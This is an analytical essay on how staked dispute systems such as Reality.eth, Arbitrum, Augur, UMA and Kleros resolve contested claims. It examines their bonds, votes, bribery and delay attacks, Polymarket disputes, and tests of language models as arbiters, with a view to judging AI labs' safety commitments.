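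Paying people to check lets one operator do the work once and claim the payment under several names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate that, unless the total reward falls as more names register, the number of independent operators can't exceed 1 + 2*d*/*c*, where *c* is the cost of running the check and *d* is the extra cost of adding a name. On Arbitrum, the limit is two operators at the default setting, and making each claim take more computing work raises it to 29. A fund that paid reviewers to check labs' safety claims would need some way to make sure that each report came from a separate review.

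Attackers can also overwhelm the people who are paying attention. Someone could flood Reality.eth with correctly answered questions to hide a false answer among them. As a remedy, the white paper proposes letting arbitrators charge a fee for every question. In *Exploiting Inattention & Optimism in DAOs*, presented at a conference in October 2022, Patka blamed the success of the attack on other users who were "undercapitalized or not paying attention".

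### When the answer is unclear

In an escalation game, people bet on what the arbitrator will decide. This is nearly the same as betting on the truth if the evidence is public and clear, but not if the arbitrator could reasonably decide either way.

The critic of the imaginary developer Calder had a 37 percent chance of proving the whole accusation, far below the two thirds needed to justify challenging a first answer. Calder could therefore post "no breach", and the critic would have good reason not to challenge it. An unchallenged answer may mean only that nobody was confident enough to bet against it. If someone asked the four questions separately, the critic could justify a bond on wording and on measurement, with a 70 percent chance on each, but not on the other two.

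Reality.eth's white paper admits that the system works badly for questions that are confusing, lack evidence, or have many plausible answers. When there are many plausible answers, people may leave an obviously wrong one uncorrected because they fear the final answer will differ from their correction. Nobody can pause a question once it is open, so if a lab's audit is unfinished, the final result may be "too early", and someone has to ask again.

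Private evidence makes this problem worse in disputes about AI labs. When a company posts a large bond, outsiders who can't see its logs can't tell whether it has proof or only money.

### The arbitrator has the last word

Reality.eth leaves the problem of finding the truth to others. According to its white paper, it "passes the problem on" to an arbitrator of the user's choice. In the first version, Edgar suggested candidates including a company, a group of trusted people and a vote of token holders such as Augur's.

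Since the person asking chooses the arbitrator, a company could ask about its own conduct and name an arbitrator friendly to it. The critic would then be betting against the company before a judge the company had chosen. According to Patka, some funds that used Reality.eth made a similar mistake by naming themselves as arbitrator. If a fund's signers then lost access to their keys, the fund had no arbitrator.

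A biased arbitrator also distorts the earlier rounds. Suppose an arbitrator sides with companies 80 percent of the time, whatever the evidence. A critic with a sound complaint has only a 20 percent chance of winning and should not post a bond, while strangers can make money by backing the company. Bonds can lower the cost of using a good arbitrator but can't correct for a bad one, so both sides need to agree on the arbitrator before they know what the dispute will be about.

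### When delay is worth more than winning

A party can delay a Reality.eth question without posting a false answer, because the rules let people repeat the current answer and each repetition restarts the clock. Someone could post the true answer with a $100 bond and then double their own bond ten times. This would take $204,700 in cash, but they would get nearly all of it back. The only direct cost would be the 2.5 percent charge on every bond except the last, or about $2,560 for ten extra days.

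A company earning $1 million a day from a disputed model would find that a bargain. The critic could pay for arbitration to stop the repetition, but arbitration takes days. The company gains from delay if the model stays on sale during the dispute, while a competitor might gain if the release has to wait.

A party can also delay settlement until the answer changes. In the price game described above, the most effective manipulation that doesn't involve censorship is to report only true prices, but keep the question open while the price is unfavourable and let the question settle when the price improves. The expected gain is fairly small, around 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations of the price movement during one settlement period. A dispute about a lab could avoid this problem if the question were whether the company was in compliance on a stated date.

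### Dispute by repeated halving

Arbitrum uses a different kind of escalation. The parties also post bonds, but each round narrows the dispute instead of enlarging it. Suppose Daria and Charlie run the same calculation of a billion steps and get different results. They agree on the starting point, so there must be a first step where their results differ. Daria states her result at the halfway mark. If Charlie accepts it, that step is in the second half, and if he rejects it, the step is in the first half. They then split that half in the same way, and so on.

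Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so a billion steps shrink to one after about 30 rounds, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Ethereum acts as the referee and checks that one step. *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) originally proposed giving the winner half of the loser's deposit and the referee the rest. The honest party wins because the referee can check the arithmetic, whereas on Reality.eth they win only if the arbitrator agrees with them.

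Each party has a clock that runs during its turn, as in chess, and loses if its time runs out. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers could exploit this rule in Arbitrum's earlier system. One account backed a false result, and its confederates, posing as defenders of the true result, challenged it and deliberately lost as slowly as possible. With ten accounts and a clock of about a week, they could delay a result for roughly 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part.

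BoLD, the replacement, has run on Arbitrum's main network since February 12, 2025. It requires each side to commit to its full record of intermediate results at the start. Bonds then support a record rather than a person, so if one honest participant drops out, another can continue. A dispute can delay a result for up to 14 days, including the initial week for objections.

An attacker can also bid to keep the other side's moves off the blockchain until the clock runs out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) models an attacker who blocks a move in an ordinary round by matching the defender's bid. The defender then keeps her money, but the attacker has to spend again to block her next attempt. A defender who needs one more move, has ten chances to make it and can bid $1 million each time forces the attacker to spend $10 million. Longer time limits therefore protect a poorer defender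 in this model, although they delay the result.

### How much should a halving game charge and pay?

Arbitrum sets its bond by the harm a false claim could do. In October 2024, the system held about $3.4 billion that users might want to withdraw. At 5 percent interest, a week's delay would cost them about $3.27 million, so Arbitrum recommended a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), which it valued at more than that. Someone designing a game for lab commitments could likewise start by estimating how much a week's delay would harm the people waiting.

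Attackers also have to pay more than defenders as the dispute goes on. Arbitrum's economic analysis proposed bonds that would make an attacker spend $6.46 for each dollar of honest defence. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* uses a ratio of ten to one, at which defending against a $1 billion attack would still require about $100 million. Honest participants would get that money back, but they have to put it up first, so Arbitrum lets them pool their funds. *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) suggests paying the winner after each round so that the winnings fund the next. If the number of simultaneous disputes doubles every round, as *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes, an honest party could take on 1,000 challengers in about ten rounds.

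Paying the winner generously can backfire, because a liar with two accounts can use the second to correct the first and collect the reward. On Reality.eth, this would return the false bond minus 2.5 percent, so a liar could cheaply test whether anyone is watching. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, prove that if only one challenger can win and the liar controls who goes first, honest challengers may lose money every time. Paying every successful challenger removes the advantage of being first, but the reward must then cover all their costs. Lee and colleagues also propose destroying part of the liar's bond, so that the liar cannot recover all of it through a friend. Arbitrum pays defenders only 1 percent of the bonds that attackers lose, plus interest for those who post the results.

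### Which questions can people settle by halving?

An escalation game requires both sides to agree on the starting point and on an exact rule for getting from each step to the next. The rule must give the same result whenever anyone applies it, and a referee must be able to check a single step. Recalculating a test score from saved model outputs might meet these requirements. A dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate does not, because even if the argument is split into smaller parts, experts still have to judge each part, and they may disagree about several at once.

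Halving also can't show that the starting data were accurate. If a company left 50 failed attempts out of its records, both sides could run the calculation correctly and agree on a misleading score. Finding out whether the company left them out takes documents or witnesses.

The referee's software can fail as well. Cartesi's *Honeypot is Dead, Long Live Honeypot* (2025) describes a test in which the company deliberately submitted a false claim to its own halving system. The honest side should have won when the other side's clock ran out, but a programming error made the software treat the dispute as if it did not exist. The system never accepted the false claim, but the dispute could not end. Because Cartesi had given nobody the power to intervene, about $1,000 of its own money is permanently locked.

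## How do staked dispute rounds and token votes settle a question?

On Reality.eth, the person asking the question names the arbitrator who makes the final decision. Augur, UMA and Kleros leave that decision to holders of the system's own token. If the system gives false answers, customers will leave and the token will lose value, so its holders should want true answers. How far that reasoning holds depends on how each system collects their votes and how much somebody else would pay to change the result.

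### Augur's dispute rounds

Augur is a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Whoever creates a bet names a person to report the result within 24 hours of the event, with some of Augur's token, REP, staked on the answer. Other holders can overturn the answer by staking enough REP on a different one, within a day in the first round and within a week in later rounds. Challengers can pool their tokens, which helps honest critics who couldn't afford Reality.eth's doubling bonds. If they collect too little, they get their tokens back and the answer stands.

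The 2018 version of *Augur* (2015), the paper that sets out the system, gives the amount they need as

*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*

where *A* is everything staked so far on all answers and *S* is the part already staked on the challengers' answer. Suppose a reporter stakes 100 REP on the claim that a lab kept its promise, and two groups of holders then fight over it:

| Round | Challengers' answer | *A* | *S* | Bond needed | Stake afterwards (kept / broken) |
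|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken | 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 / 200 |
| 2 | Kept | 300 | 100 | 300 | 400 / 200 |
| 3 | Broken | 600 | 200 | 600 | 400 / 800 |
| 4 | Kept | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 / 800 |

After each successful challenge, the new answer has twice as much staked on it as all the others combined. The formula *B* = 2*A* − 3*S* is designed to produce this ratio, since it is a rearrangement of *B* + *S* = 2(*A* − *S*). Introducing a third answer costs more than restoring an old one. After round 2, for example, someone who thought the question itself was defective would need to stake 1,200 REP, while someone returning to "broken" would need 600.

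Under the 2018 rule, the winners divide the losers' stake in proportion to what each winner staked. If nobody overturns the answer after round 4, the winners, who staked 1,600 REP in total, share the losers' 800 REP. Each winner therefore gains half of their stake, whether they joined in round 2 or round 4.

The second version of *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019) kept the formula but destroyed 20 percent of the losing stake. In the example, 160 REP are destroyed and the winners share the other 640, a gain of 40 percent. This makes it more expensive for a liar to correct their own false answer from a second account. It also raises the chance of success that an honest challenger needs, from two thirds, as on Reality.eth, to 1/1.4, or about 71 percent. The critic of the imaginary developer Calder, who had a 70 percent chance on wording, would just meet the Reality.eth threshold but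 fall slightly short of Augur's.

Augur slows a dispute down as the bonds grow. Once a bond exceeds 0.02 percent of all REP, the next round must wait for a new weekly period, so that honest holders have time to raise the money. If a bond reaches 2.5 percent, Augur ends the rounds and splits the token.

### When the token splits

The 2019 design had 11 million REP, and triggering a split, or fork, required a bond of at least 275,000 REP. In the example above, the twelfth bond would be large enough. Reaching it would take about seven weeks even if each side paid promptly, and the fork can last another 60 days, during which no other disputed bet on Augur can settle.

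A fork creates a separate copy of Augur for each possible answer, here "kept", "broken" and "invalid". Every holder must move their tokens into one copy and cannot move them back. Those who staked during the rounds must use the copy for the answer they backed. Under the 2019 rules, anyone who does nothing loses the use of their tokens. The copy that receives the most REP determines the official answer. Holders who staked on the true answer during the rounds receive new tokens as a reward. Peterson and colleagues put this reward at 40 percent, but Augur's *Forking Explained* gives 50 percent.

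Holders should choose the copy that matches reality because nobody wants to bet on a platform that has just paid the wrong side. Without bets there are no fees, and a REP token is worth little without a claim on fees. A majority can impose a false answer on one bet, but it cannot make customers use the false copy. Tokens in that copy should therefore become worthless even if it wins the fork, while tokens in the true copy should keep their value even if it loses.

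All this assumes that customers can recognise the true copy, and Peterson and colleagues give an example in which they might not. In 2006, the betting site TradeSports took bets on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. News media around the world reported that it did so on July 5. But the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it, so TradeSports ruled that the condition had not been met. On Augur, token holders could have split between the bet's wording and its intent, and both tokens might have kept some value. The dispute over when Anthropic owes an external review could divide people in the same way, because a table and a clause in its policy support different answers.

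Holders can also answer "invalid" if a question is ambiguous or subjective. Augur then pays all outcomes equally. That is a tolerable way to end a bet, but it would leave a critic who accused a lab of inadequate safeguards without a finding.

Another problem arises when one side controls the evidence. In another of the paper's examples, a bettor names her own website as the source that decides the bet, then edits it after every round. Honest holders check the site, stake on what they see, and lose money whichever answer survives. Using a developer's own web page to decide a safety dispute would carry the same risk, unless the criteria specified a dated copy.

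### UMA's secret ballot

UMA settles disputed bets for Polymarket, a much larger prediction market, and also serves other systems on Ethereum. It accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. According to Polymarket, a person proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. The first dispute leads to a new proposal, and if someone disputes that too, UMA's token holders vote on the question. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that in August 2025 UMA began accepting Polymarket proposals only from an approved list of proposers.

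According to UMA's *FAQs*, a successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond, and an unsuccessful one loses their own. With a $750 bond, a disputer wins $375 or loses $750, so they again need a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. But the bond doesn't grow with the amount of money that depends on the answer, so the system relies on the token vote for the rest of its protection against wrong answers.

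Holders must stake their tokens before they can vote. They have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it, so nobody can copy anyone else's answer. An answer wins only if it has the support of 65 percent of all staked tokens and at least 5 million tokens take part. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that if no answer meets both thresholds, the question moves to the next round, and after four such failures it can be deleted. Voters can also answer that the proposal came too early, for example when someone declares the winner five minutes before a match ends. That answer would also suit a claim about a lab whose audit was still under way.

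The 65 percent rule makes it harder to obtain a false verdict but easier to cause a deadlock. Suppose honest voters have 20 million tokens staked and all of them vote. An attacker would need to stake about 37 million more to dictate the answer, but only about 11 million to stop any answer from reaching 65 percent. Blocking is even easier when some voters are absent, because their tokens still count towards the total. A deadlock might satisfy a company that only wanted to avoid a finding of breach.

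UMA voters lose 0.1 percent of their staked tokens each time they miss a vote or choose an answer that doesn't win. UMA divides these penalties among those who chose the winning answer. If 16 million of 20 million staked tokens back the winning answer, holders of the other 4 million lose 4,000 tokens in total. A voter with 10,000 staked tokens then gains 2.5 tokens for choosing the winning answer, or loses 10 otherwise. Staking also earns about 17 percent a year before penalties.

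These are small sums, and UMA acknowledges that the "real security" comes from the token's price, which would probably collapse if voters corrupted an answer. Stakers have to wait seven days to withdraw, so they could not easily sell before the price fell.

### Kleros's random juries

In Kleros, only a few token holders vote on each dispute. Holders stake tokens in a court for a particular subject, and the system draws jurors from them at random. Those who stake more are more likely to be drawn. Jurors who vote with the majority share a fee, and those in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority. A party unhappy with the result can pay for an appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of three is followed by one of seven, then fifteen.

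Panel members are chosen at random, so an attacker doesn't know in advance whom to influence. Larger panels also make it less likely that someone with a minority of the stake gets a majority of the seats by luck. Someone who controls 30 percent of the stake in a court has about a 22 percent chance of a majority on a panel of three, 13 percent on a panel of seven and 5 percent on a panel of fifteen.

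By the same arithmetic, appeals to larger juries make a correct ruling less likely when most jurors would get the question wrong. If each juror independently has a 40 percent chance of being right, a jury of three reaches the right answer by majority vote 35 percent of the time, and a jury of fifteen only 21 percent. Most jurors may well misjudge whether a biology test was sensitive enough to rule out a dangerous capability, unless the court admits only people who know the field.

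### Why would voters tell the truth?

Software cannot check which voters were right, so all of these votes reward people for agreeing with one another. Let *q* be the chance that the winning answer will be "broken". A voter gains *g* for matching the winning answer and loses *l* otherwise. On average, voting "broken" earns *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*, and voting "kept" earns (1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*. Voting "broken" therefore earns more whenever *q* is more than one half. Neither expression includes the voter's own view of the evidence, so that view matters financially only as a clue to how others will vote.

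A vote therefore pays when it matches what everyone expects, so honesty and a shared lie are both stable outcomes. The argument for expecting honesty comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without communicating. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, simply because others were likely to think of it too. Similarly, if voters cannot trust each other to coordinate on a lie, the truth should be the answer they most expect from one another.

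The argument that voters will converge on the truth is convincing when the question is who won a football match. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, claims only that the truth will "often" be the meeting point, and it looks for a different design for cases that take real effort to review. With UMA's figures, a voter with $100,000 staked would lose $100 for a wrong vote and might gain $25 for a right one. If careful reading raised their chance of matching the winner from 60 to 90 percent, it would be worth 0.3 × $125, or $37.50. Few experts would read a long technical report on a model's safeguards for that amount. The same reading would be worth $3,750 to someone with $10 million staked, so the largest holders, who have the most votes, are also the most likely to be informed.

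Voters who haven't read the material need another way to predict how others will vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* refers them to the question's written rules, any source the question names, and discussions on UMA's chat server. Open discussion lets one person share their research with every voter. It also lets someone with many tokens announce a view before the sealed vote, and others may vote the same way because they expect that view to win.

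The theory is even weaker when the evidence is private. UMA says it can verify real-world events only where voters can check "public, credible evidence" for themselves. If the logs that would prove a breach are inside the company, voters cannot see them and so cannot converge on the true answer. They may instead converge on the company's announcement simply because everyone has read it.

### How much must it cost to corrupt the vote?

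A token vote is safe from a calculating attacker if corrupting it costs more than it yields. For Augur, the worst case is a fork that the attacker wins. The attacker could then settle every open bet on the platform, so the possible gain is all the money in those bets, *I*, plus any bets elsewhere that copy Augur's answers, *E*. To win, the attacker has to move more REP into a false copy than honest holders move into the true one. If honest holders move a share *s* of all tokens, the tokens are worth *V* in total, and those in the false copy become worthless, the attack costs *sV*. The condition is

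*I* + *E* < *sV*

Peterson and colleagues assume that honest holders will move at least half of all tokens to the true copy, because anyone who doesn't move their tokens loses them. They also allow for outside bets up to half the size of those on Augur. Then 1.5*I* < 0.5*V*, so the tokens must be worth at least three times the open bets. A platform holding $10 million in bets would need tokens worth $30 million. Augur aims for five times to leave a margin. It raises its fees when the tokens fall short, which should make REP more attractive and discourage new bets. The 2018 version required 7.5 times, which corresponds to only a fifth of the tokens moving to the true copy.

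The weak point is *E*, the money at stake outside Augur. Anyone can run a bet elsewhere that pays out according to Augur's answer, without telling Augur or paying it a fee, and Peterson and colleagues accept that nobody can measure the total. They reported no significant outside betting in 2019, but in disputes about AI labs, almost all the money at stake would be outside Augur. If a finding of breach would delay a product worth $500 million to its developer, the condition requires tokens worth more than $1 billion, even if nobody places a bet.

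Augur is much smaller than that. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* put the price of REP at around $0.78 in late January 2026, which values 11 million tokens at about $8.6 million. Under the paper's assumptions, that is enough to protect answers worth up to about $4.3 million in total to an attacker. The bond that starts a fork would cost about $215,000.

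UMA relies on a looser version of the same condition. Its FAQs give two different thresholds for an attack, 65 percent of all UMA tokens and 65 percent of staked tokens. The second matches the voting rules, since only staked tokens can vote, and it is easier to reach. The attacker's loss depends on how far the token's price falls. A group with $20 million staked would lose $2 million if a bad verdict cut the price by 10 percent, so it could profit from any verdict worth more than that. An obviously wrong answer to a simple question might destroy the token's value, but a doubtful ruling on what "adequate safeguards" means, which is the kind a developer would want to buy, might hardly move the price.

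Individual voters can also have outside interests. A voter with $100,000 staked and a $5,000 bet on the false answer risks a $100 penalty by voting for that answer to protect the bet. This worry is realistic because a Wall Street Journal investigation linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy’s May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

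### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

An attacker may not need to buy any tokens. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that works by changing how voters expect one another to vote. It is usually called the P + epsilon attack because the briber offers the normal reward (P) plus a little extra (epsilon).

Suppose Calder has broken its promise, and 99 voters will each earn $100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Calder publicly offers $110 to anyone who votes "kept" and ends up in the minority. A smart contract holds the money, so voters don't have to trust Calder to pay.

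| | Most others vote "broken" | Most others vote "kept" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "broken" (the truth) | $100 | $0 |
| Vote "kept" without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| Vote "kept" with the bribe | $110 | $100 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "kept" pays better whatever the others do. If all the voters see this, they all vote "kept", and Calder owes them nothing because they are all in the majority. At most 49 of the 99 voters can be in a minority, so Calder only has to set aside $5,390, and it gets the money back when the false answer wins.

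Sealed votes don't prevent this, because voters open them afterwards and the contract can then check who qualifies. A critic could promise a matching bribe for the truth, but the outcome would then depend on who deposits more, and a large company would expect to win. The voters could also organise against Calder, with 50 voting "broken" and 49 voting "kept" to collect the bribe. Calder would then pay $5,390 and still lose the vote. But everybody would rather be one of the 49, and strangers might find it hard to agree on who has to vote honestly.

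Kleros's appeals make the bribe more expensive to sustain. Each new panel is about twice the size of the last, so the briber must keep doubling the deposit. A briber who runs short at any stage may have to pay everyone who took the offer. A rich briber facing a poor opponent might still outlast the appeals.

UMA would reply that its voters also own tokens, which would lose value after a false verdict. This works well against one person who owns most of the stake, but less well against a bribe spread over many small holders, because each can reason that their own vote won't change the verdict or the price. Taking the bribe protects them from the penalty at no visible cost, even though they would all be better off if everyone refused.

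Augur's fork handles this problem better than anything else in the three systems. A holder who moves 1,000 REP into a false copy is left with 1,000 worthless tokens whatever other people do. To persuade that holder, the briber has to offer the tokens' full value and pay it even if the false copy wins, so the otherwise free bribe costs about as much as buying the tokens. The protection fails only where Augur's basic assumption does, in disputes so unclear that tokens in the false copy would keep some of their value.

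### Augur Lituus

Augur's current developers want to make attacks on a fork even more expensive. Their proposed system, Augur Lituus, would restore the supply of REP after a fork by creating new tokens and auctioning them. An attacker who had bought enough REP to win the fork would then have to buy control again. According to The Defiant, the developers estimate that an attack would cost about 134 percent of the value of all the tokens, up from about 92 percent under the older design. Both figures exceed the 50 percent that Peterson and colleagues used as a cautious minimum.

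Lituus was still a proposal in mid-2026, when a live fork was testing the older mechanism. Even if the estimate is right, Lituus would raise the cost of an attack only from about $7.9 million to $11.5 million at the January price, although buying that many tokens would push the price up. Neither sum is much of an obstacle for a developer whose next model could earn more than that in a few days.

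## How well have staked systems decided real disputes?

Nearly all the evidence comes from Polymarket, which has sent its disputed bets to UMA's token holders since 2022. Its records show how often people object to an answer and which answer wins, but not how often the voters were right, because Polymarket treats the winning answer as the outcome.

### How often does anyone object?

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 1, 2026, people had proposed 2,123,464 answers to Polymarket questions through UMA, and others had disputed 4,334 of them, or about one in 490. UMA's design depends on a low rate because each vote takes days, and most bets concern things anyone can look up, such as a final score.

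Most of the disputes that reach a vote are simple too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by their result:

| Result | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.93% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.77% |
| No | 640 | 19.26% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.05% |

Token holders can easily correct an answer that came too early, because they usually need only a date and the text of the rules.

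The other 1,531 votes include the hard cases, but the results don't show which they are. A "no" could mean that a team plainly lost, or that voters argued for two days over a definition. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) covers 558 disputed bets collected in October 2025. Sport accounted for 31.5 percent of them, politics for 20.4 percent and cryptocurrency for 16.7 percent. Traders had exchanged about $972 million on those bets, so disputes can involve a lot of money even when they are rare.

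The overall rate is a poor guide to lab commitments. It is low because Polymarket runs many bets that nobody has reason to question. People would probably take a claim about a lab to a staked system only once they disagreed about it, so most such claims would resemble Polymarket's disputed bets.

### What went wrong in three Polymarket bets?

In March 2025, Polymarket had a bet, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" and others challenged it, but UMA's process confirmed it. Liu and colleagues point out that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement at the time and that the bet was not yet ready to settle. The right response was therefore probably "too early", which is the most common result.

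The fault lay with the voters, since neither the facts nor the wording explains that result. Polymarket called the result an unprecedented governance attack by a large UMA holder, according to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. UMA now requires 65 percent of staked tokens to agree, so a holder with less than that needs other people to vote the same way. They may do so without conspiring, because they expect the large holder's answer to win.

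The second bet asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues recount that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces did not match. People proposed and disputed both answers before the token holders settled on "no". Protos' *Crypto traders 'talking to lawyers' over Polymarket's Zelenskyy suit bet* put the bet at $242 million and reported complaints that a few UMA holders had dictated the result. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, rejected the claims of manipulation.

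The dispute arose because the bet's rules did not make clear what counted as a suit. More evidence would not have helped, since everyone could already see the photographs. Even honest voters would have had to choose a definition after people had placed their bets, knowing who would gain from each one. Voters judging a promise of "adequate" safeguards would face the same problem, with less agreement about what "adequate" normally means.

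The third bet was on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale only on June 1, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), traders challenged two proposed answers of "no", which sent the question to a vote. Polymarket then posted a bulletin telling voters that confirmation from outside the bet's timeframe "does not qualify". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that "no" won on June 3 with 98.6 percent of the voting power.

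Here too the wording was at fault, and Polymarket made matters worse by clarifying it so late. The dispute was over whether the news of the sale also had to come out by May 31, not over when Strategy sold. Two versions of the bet with later deadlines settled as "yes" without dispute. The near-unanimous vote does not show that the question was clear, because UMA pays voters for matching one another, and each voter had a good idea from the bulletin of what the others would choose.

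The bulletin's rule would reward secrecy if applied to safety commitments. Suppose a developer promises to finish outside testing by May 31, and an audit in July finds that it never did. If only evidence available by May 31 counts, voters could find no breach. Resolution criteria for a lab's commitment therefore need two dates, one for the promised act and a later one for the evidence.

On July 3, after the vote on the Strategy market, two traders who had bet on "yes" sued Polymarket in a New York state court. They say that Polymarket added the confirmation requirement afterwards, and that the original rules named information from Strategy as the primary source, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) adds that they are seeking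 an injunction as well as damages. Some of the traders who lost the Zelenskyy bet also discussed suing. Losing traders have evidently not accepted a token vote as final when enough money was involved, and a company told to delay a product would have far more reason to sue.

Polymarket has had similar trouble with a bet on whether it would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. Traders put more than $59 million on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November, Polymarket opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that made it "live", and the question went to a vote. AI companies often give a new model to a few customers first, so a promise to do something "before release" could produce the same dispute.

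### Who casts the votes?

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of UMA's voting records. It linked most active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that about one in five disputes included a voter who stood to gain or lose money from the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. A Bloomberg investigation found that nine wallets held a majority, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*.

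One holder may own several wallets, in which case control is even more concentrated than it appears from these numbers, and a single wallet may also hold tokens for many people. Either way, an attacker or a lobbyist would only have to win over whoever controls a few wallets. UMA lacks the protection that Kleros gets from drawing its jurors at random.

A voter known as Scout told the Journal that he regularly votes on bets in which he holds a position, and said that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since few people will study the rules of an obscure bet unless they have money on it. But UMA lets such traders decide the outcome, and gives their votes more weight if they stake more tokens. A court would call them as witnesses and keep them off the jury.

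Lambur told the Journal that the conflicted votes had not changed any results and were "meaningless to the final resolution". That is plausible as a claim about the count, since removing a few interested voters makes no difference when an answer wins with 98 percent of the vote. It is less convincing as a defence of the system, because an interested voter may also sway people who have no position. The Journal may also have missed traders who bet from one account and vote from another, so one in five is better read as a minimum.

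According to Webull, Polymarket replied that only about 0.2 percent of its contracts trigger a UMA vote, which is close to the rate in the data Jia and colleagues compiled. It also said that UMA makes the process transparent across the market and avoids relying on a central decision-maker. Neither reply addresses how the votes go when they happen. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements were coming.

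Polymarket had another reason to use outside voters. Chepkova notes that this strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the US regulator for such markets. An AI company might find a token vote attractive for a similar reason. It could say it had submitted to outside judgment, yet no identifiable person would be responsible for the verdict.

Conflicts of interest would be much harder to find in a dispute about an AI lab. The Journal could compare votes with bets because both are on public blockchains. It could not have checked in the same way whether a voter owned shares in an AI company, had a contract to supply it with chips or worked for a competitor. A system for lab disputes would need voters to disclose such interests and somebody with the power to check the disclosures, which would be difficult to arrange with anonymous token holders.

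### Augur's literal readers and its test fork

Augur had a dispute over wording much earlier. In 2018, its users bet on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the November elections. The Democrats won a majority, but the bet closed in December, before the new members took their seats. Some people went by the question's intent and said the Democrats had won, while others read it literally and said the Republicans still controlled the House on the closing date.

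Both groups had the facts right but read the question differently. A larger bond could show only how strongly each side expected its reading to prevail, and a vote by a larger group would not have established which reading was right. The question's writer could have prevented the dispute by asking which party would win the most seats. Writers of safety commitments face the same choice between wording a commitment around the event they care about and wording it around the date on which they plan to check it.

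In 2026, people who wanted to test Augur's fork mechanism deliberately provoked a fork over a bet on Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon. There was no real disagreement about the mission.

A staged fork is a sensible way to find software faults and to learn how many holders move their tokens in time. It is much weaker evidence that the system resists corruption, because nobody has a large enough reason to buy a false answer about a spaceflight. The Moon mission was also an easy subject because anyone could see what happened, and a fork over whether a safeguard was adequate would be a much harder test.

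### Could an AI model judge instead?

An AI model holds no tokens or bets, and it can read a long document for a few cents. Wen and colleagues tested how closely models' answers would match UMA's results. They asked five models with web search to apply the rules of 259 Polymarket bets that had been disputed and had since settled. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. In a separate experiment, four of the models tried to predict from a bet's rules whether anyone would dispute it.

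| Model | Agreement with the final result | Same answer all three times | Accuracy in predicting disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% | 54.10% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% | 47.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% | 57.01% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% | 39.98% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% | not tested |

These models are well behind the best ones available now, so current models might score higher. But a higher score would not necessarily mean better judgment, because the experiment measured agreement with UMA, not accuracy. A model would lose a mark for correctly rejecting the claim about the Ukrainian mineral deal, which UMA's voters wrongly accepted.

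A model's accuracy can differ widely from its rate of agreement with UMA. Suppose that UMA is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no disputes and a model agrees with it on 90. If the model disagrees only on the ten disputes that UMA got wrong, it is right every time. If it disagrees only on disputes that UMA got right, it is also wrong on the ten that UMA got wrong, so it is right only 80 times. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to establish the right answers independently, and a bet like the one on Zelenskyy's suit may not have a right answer.

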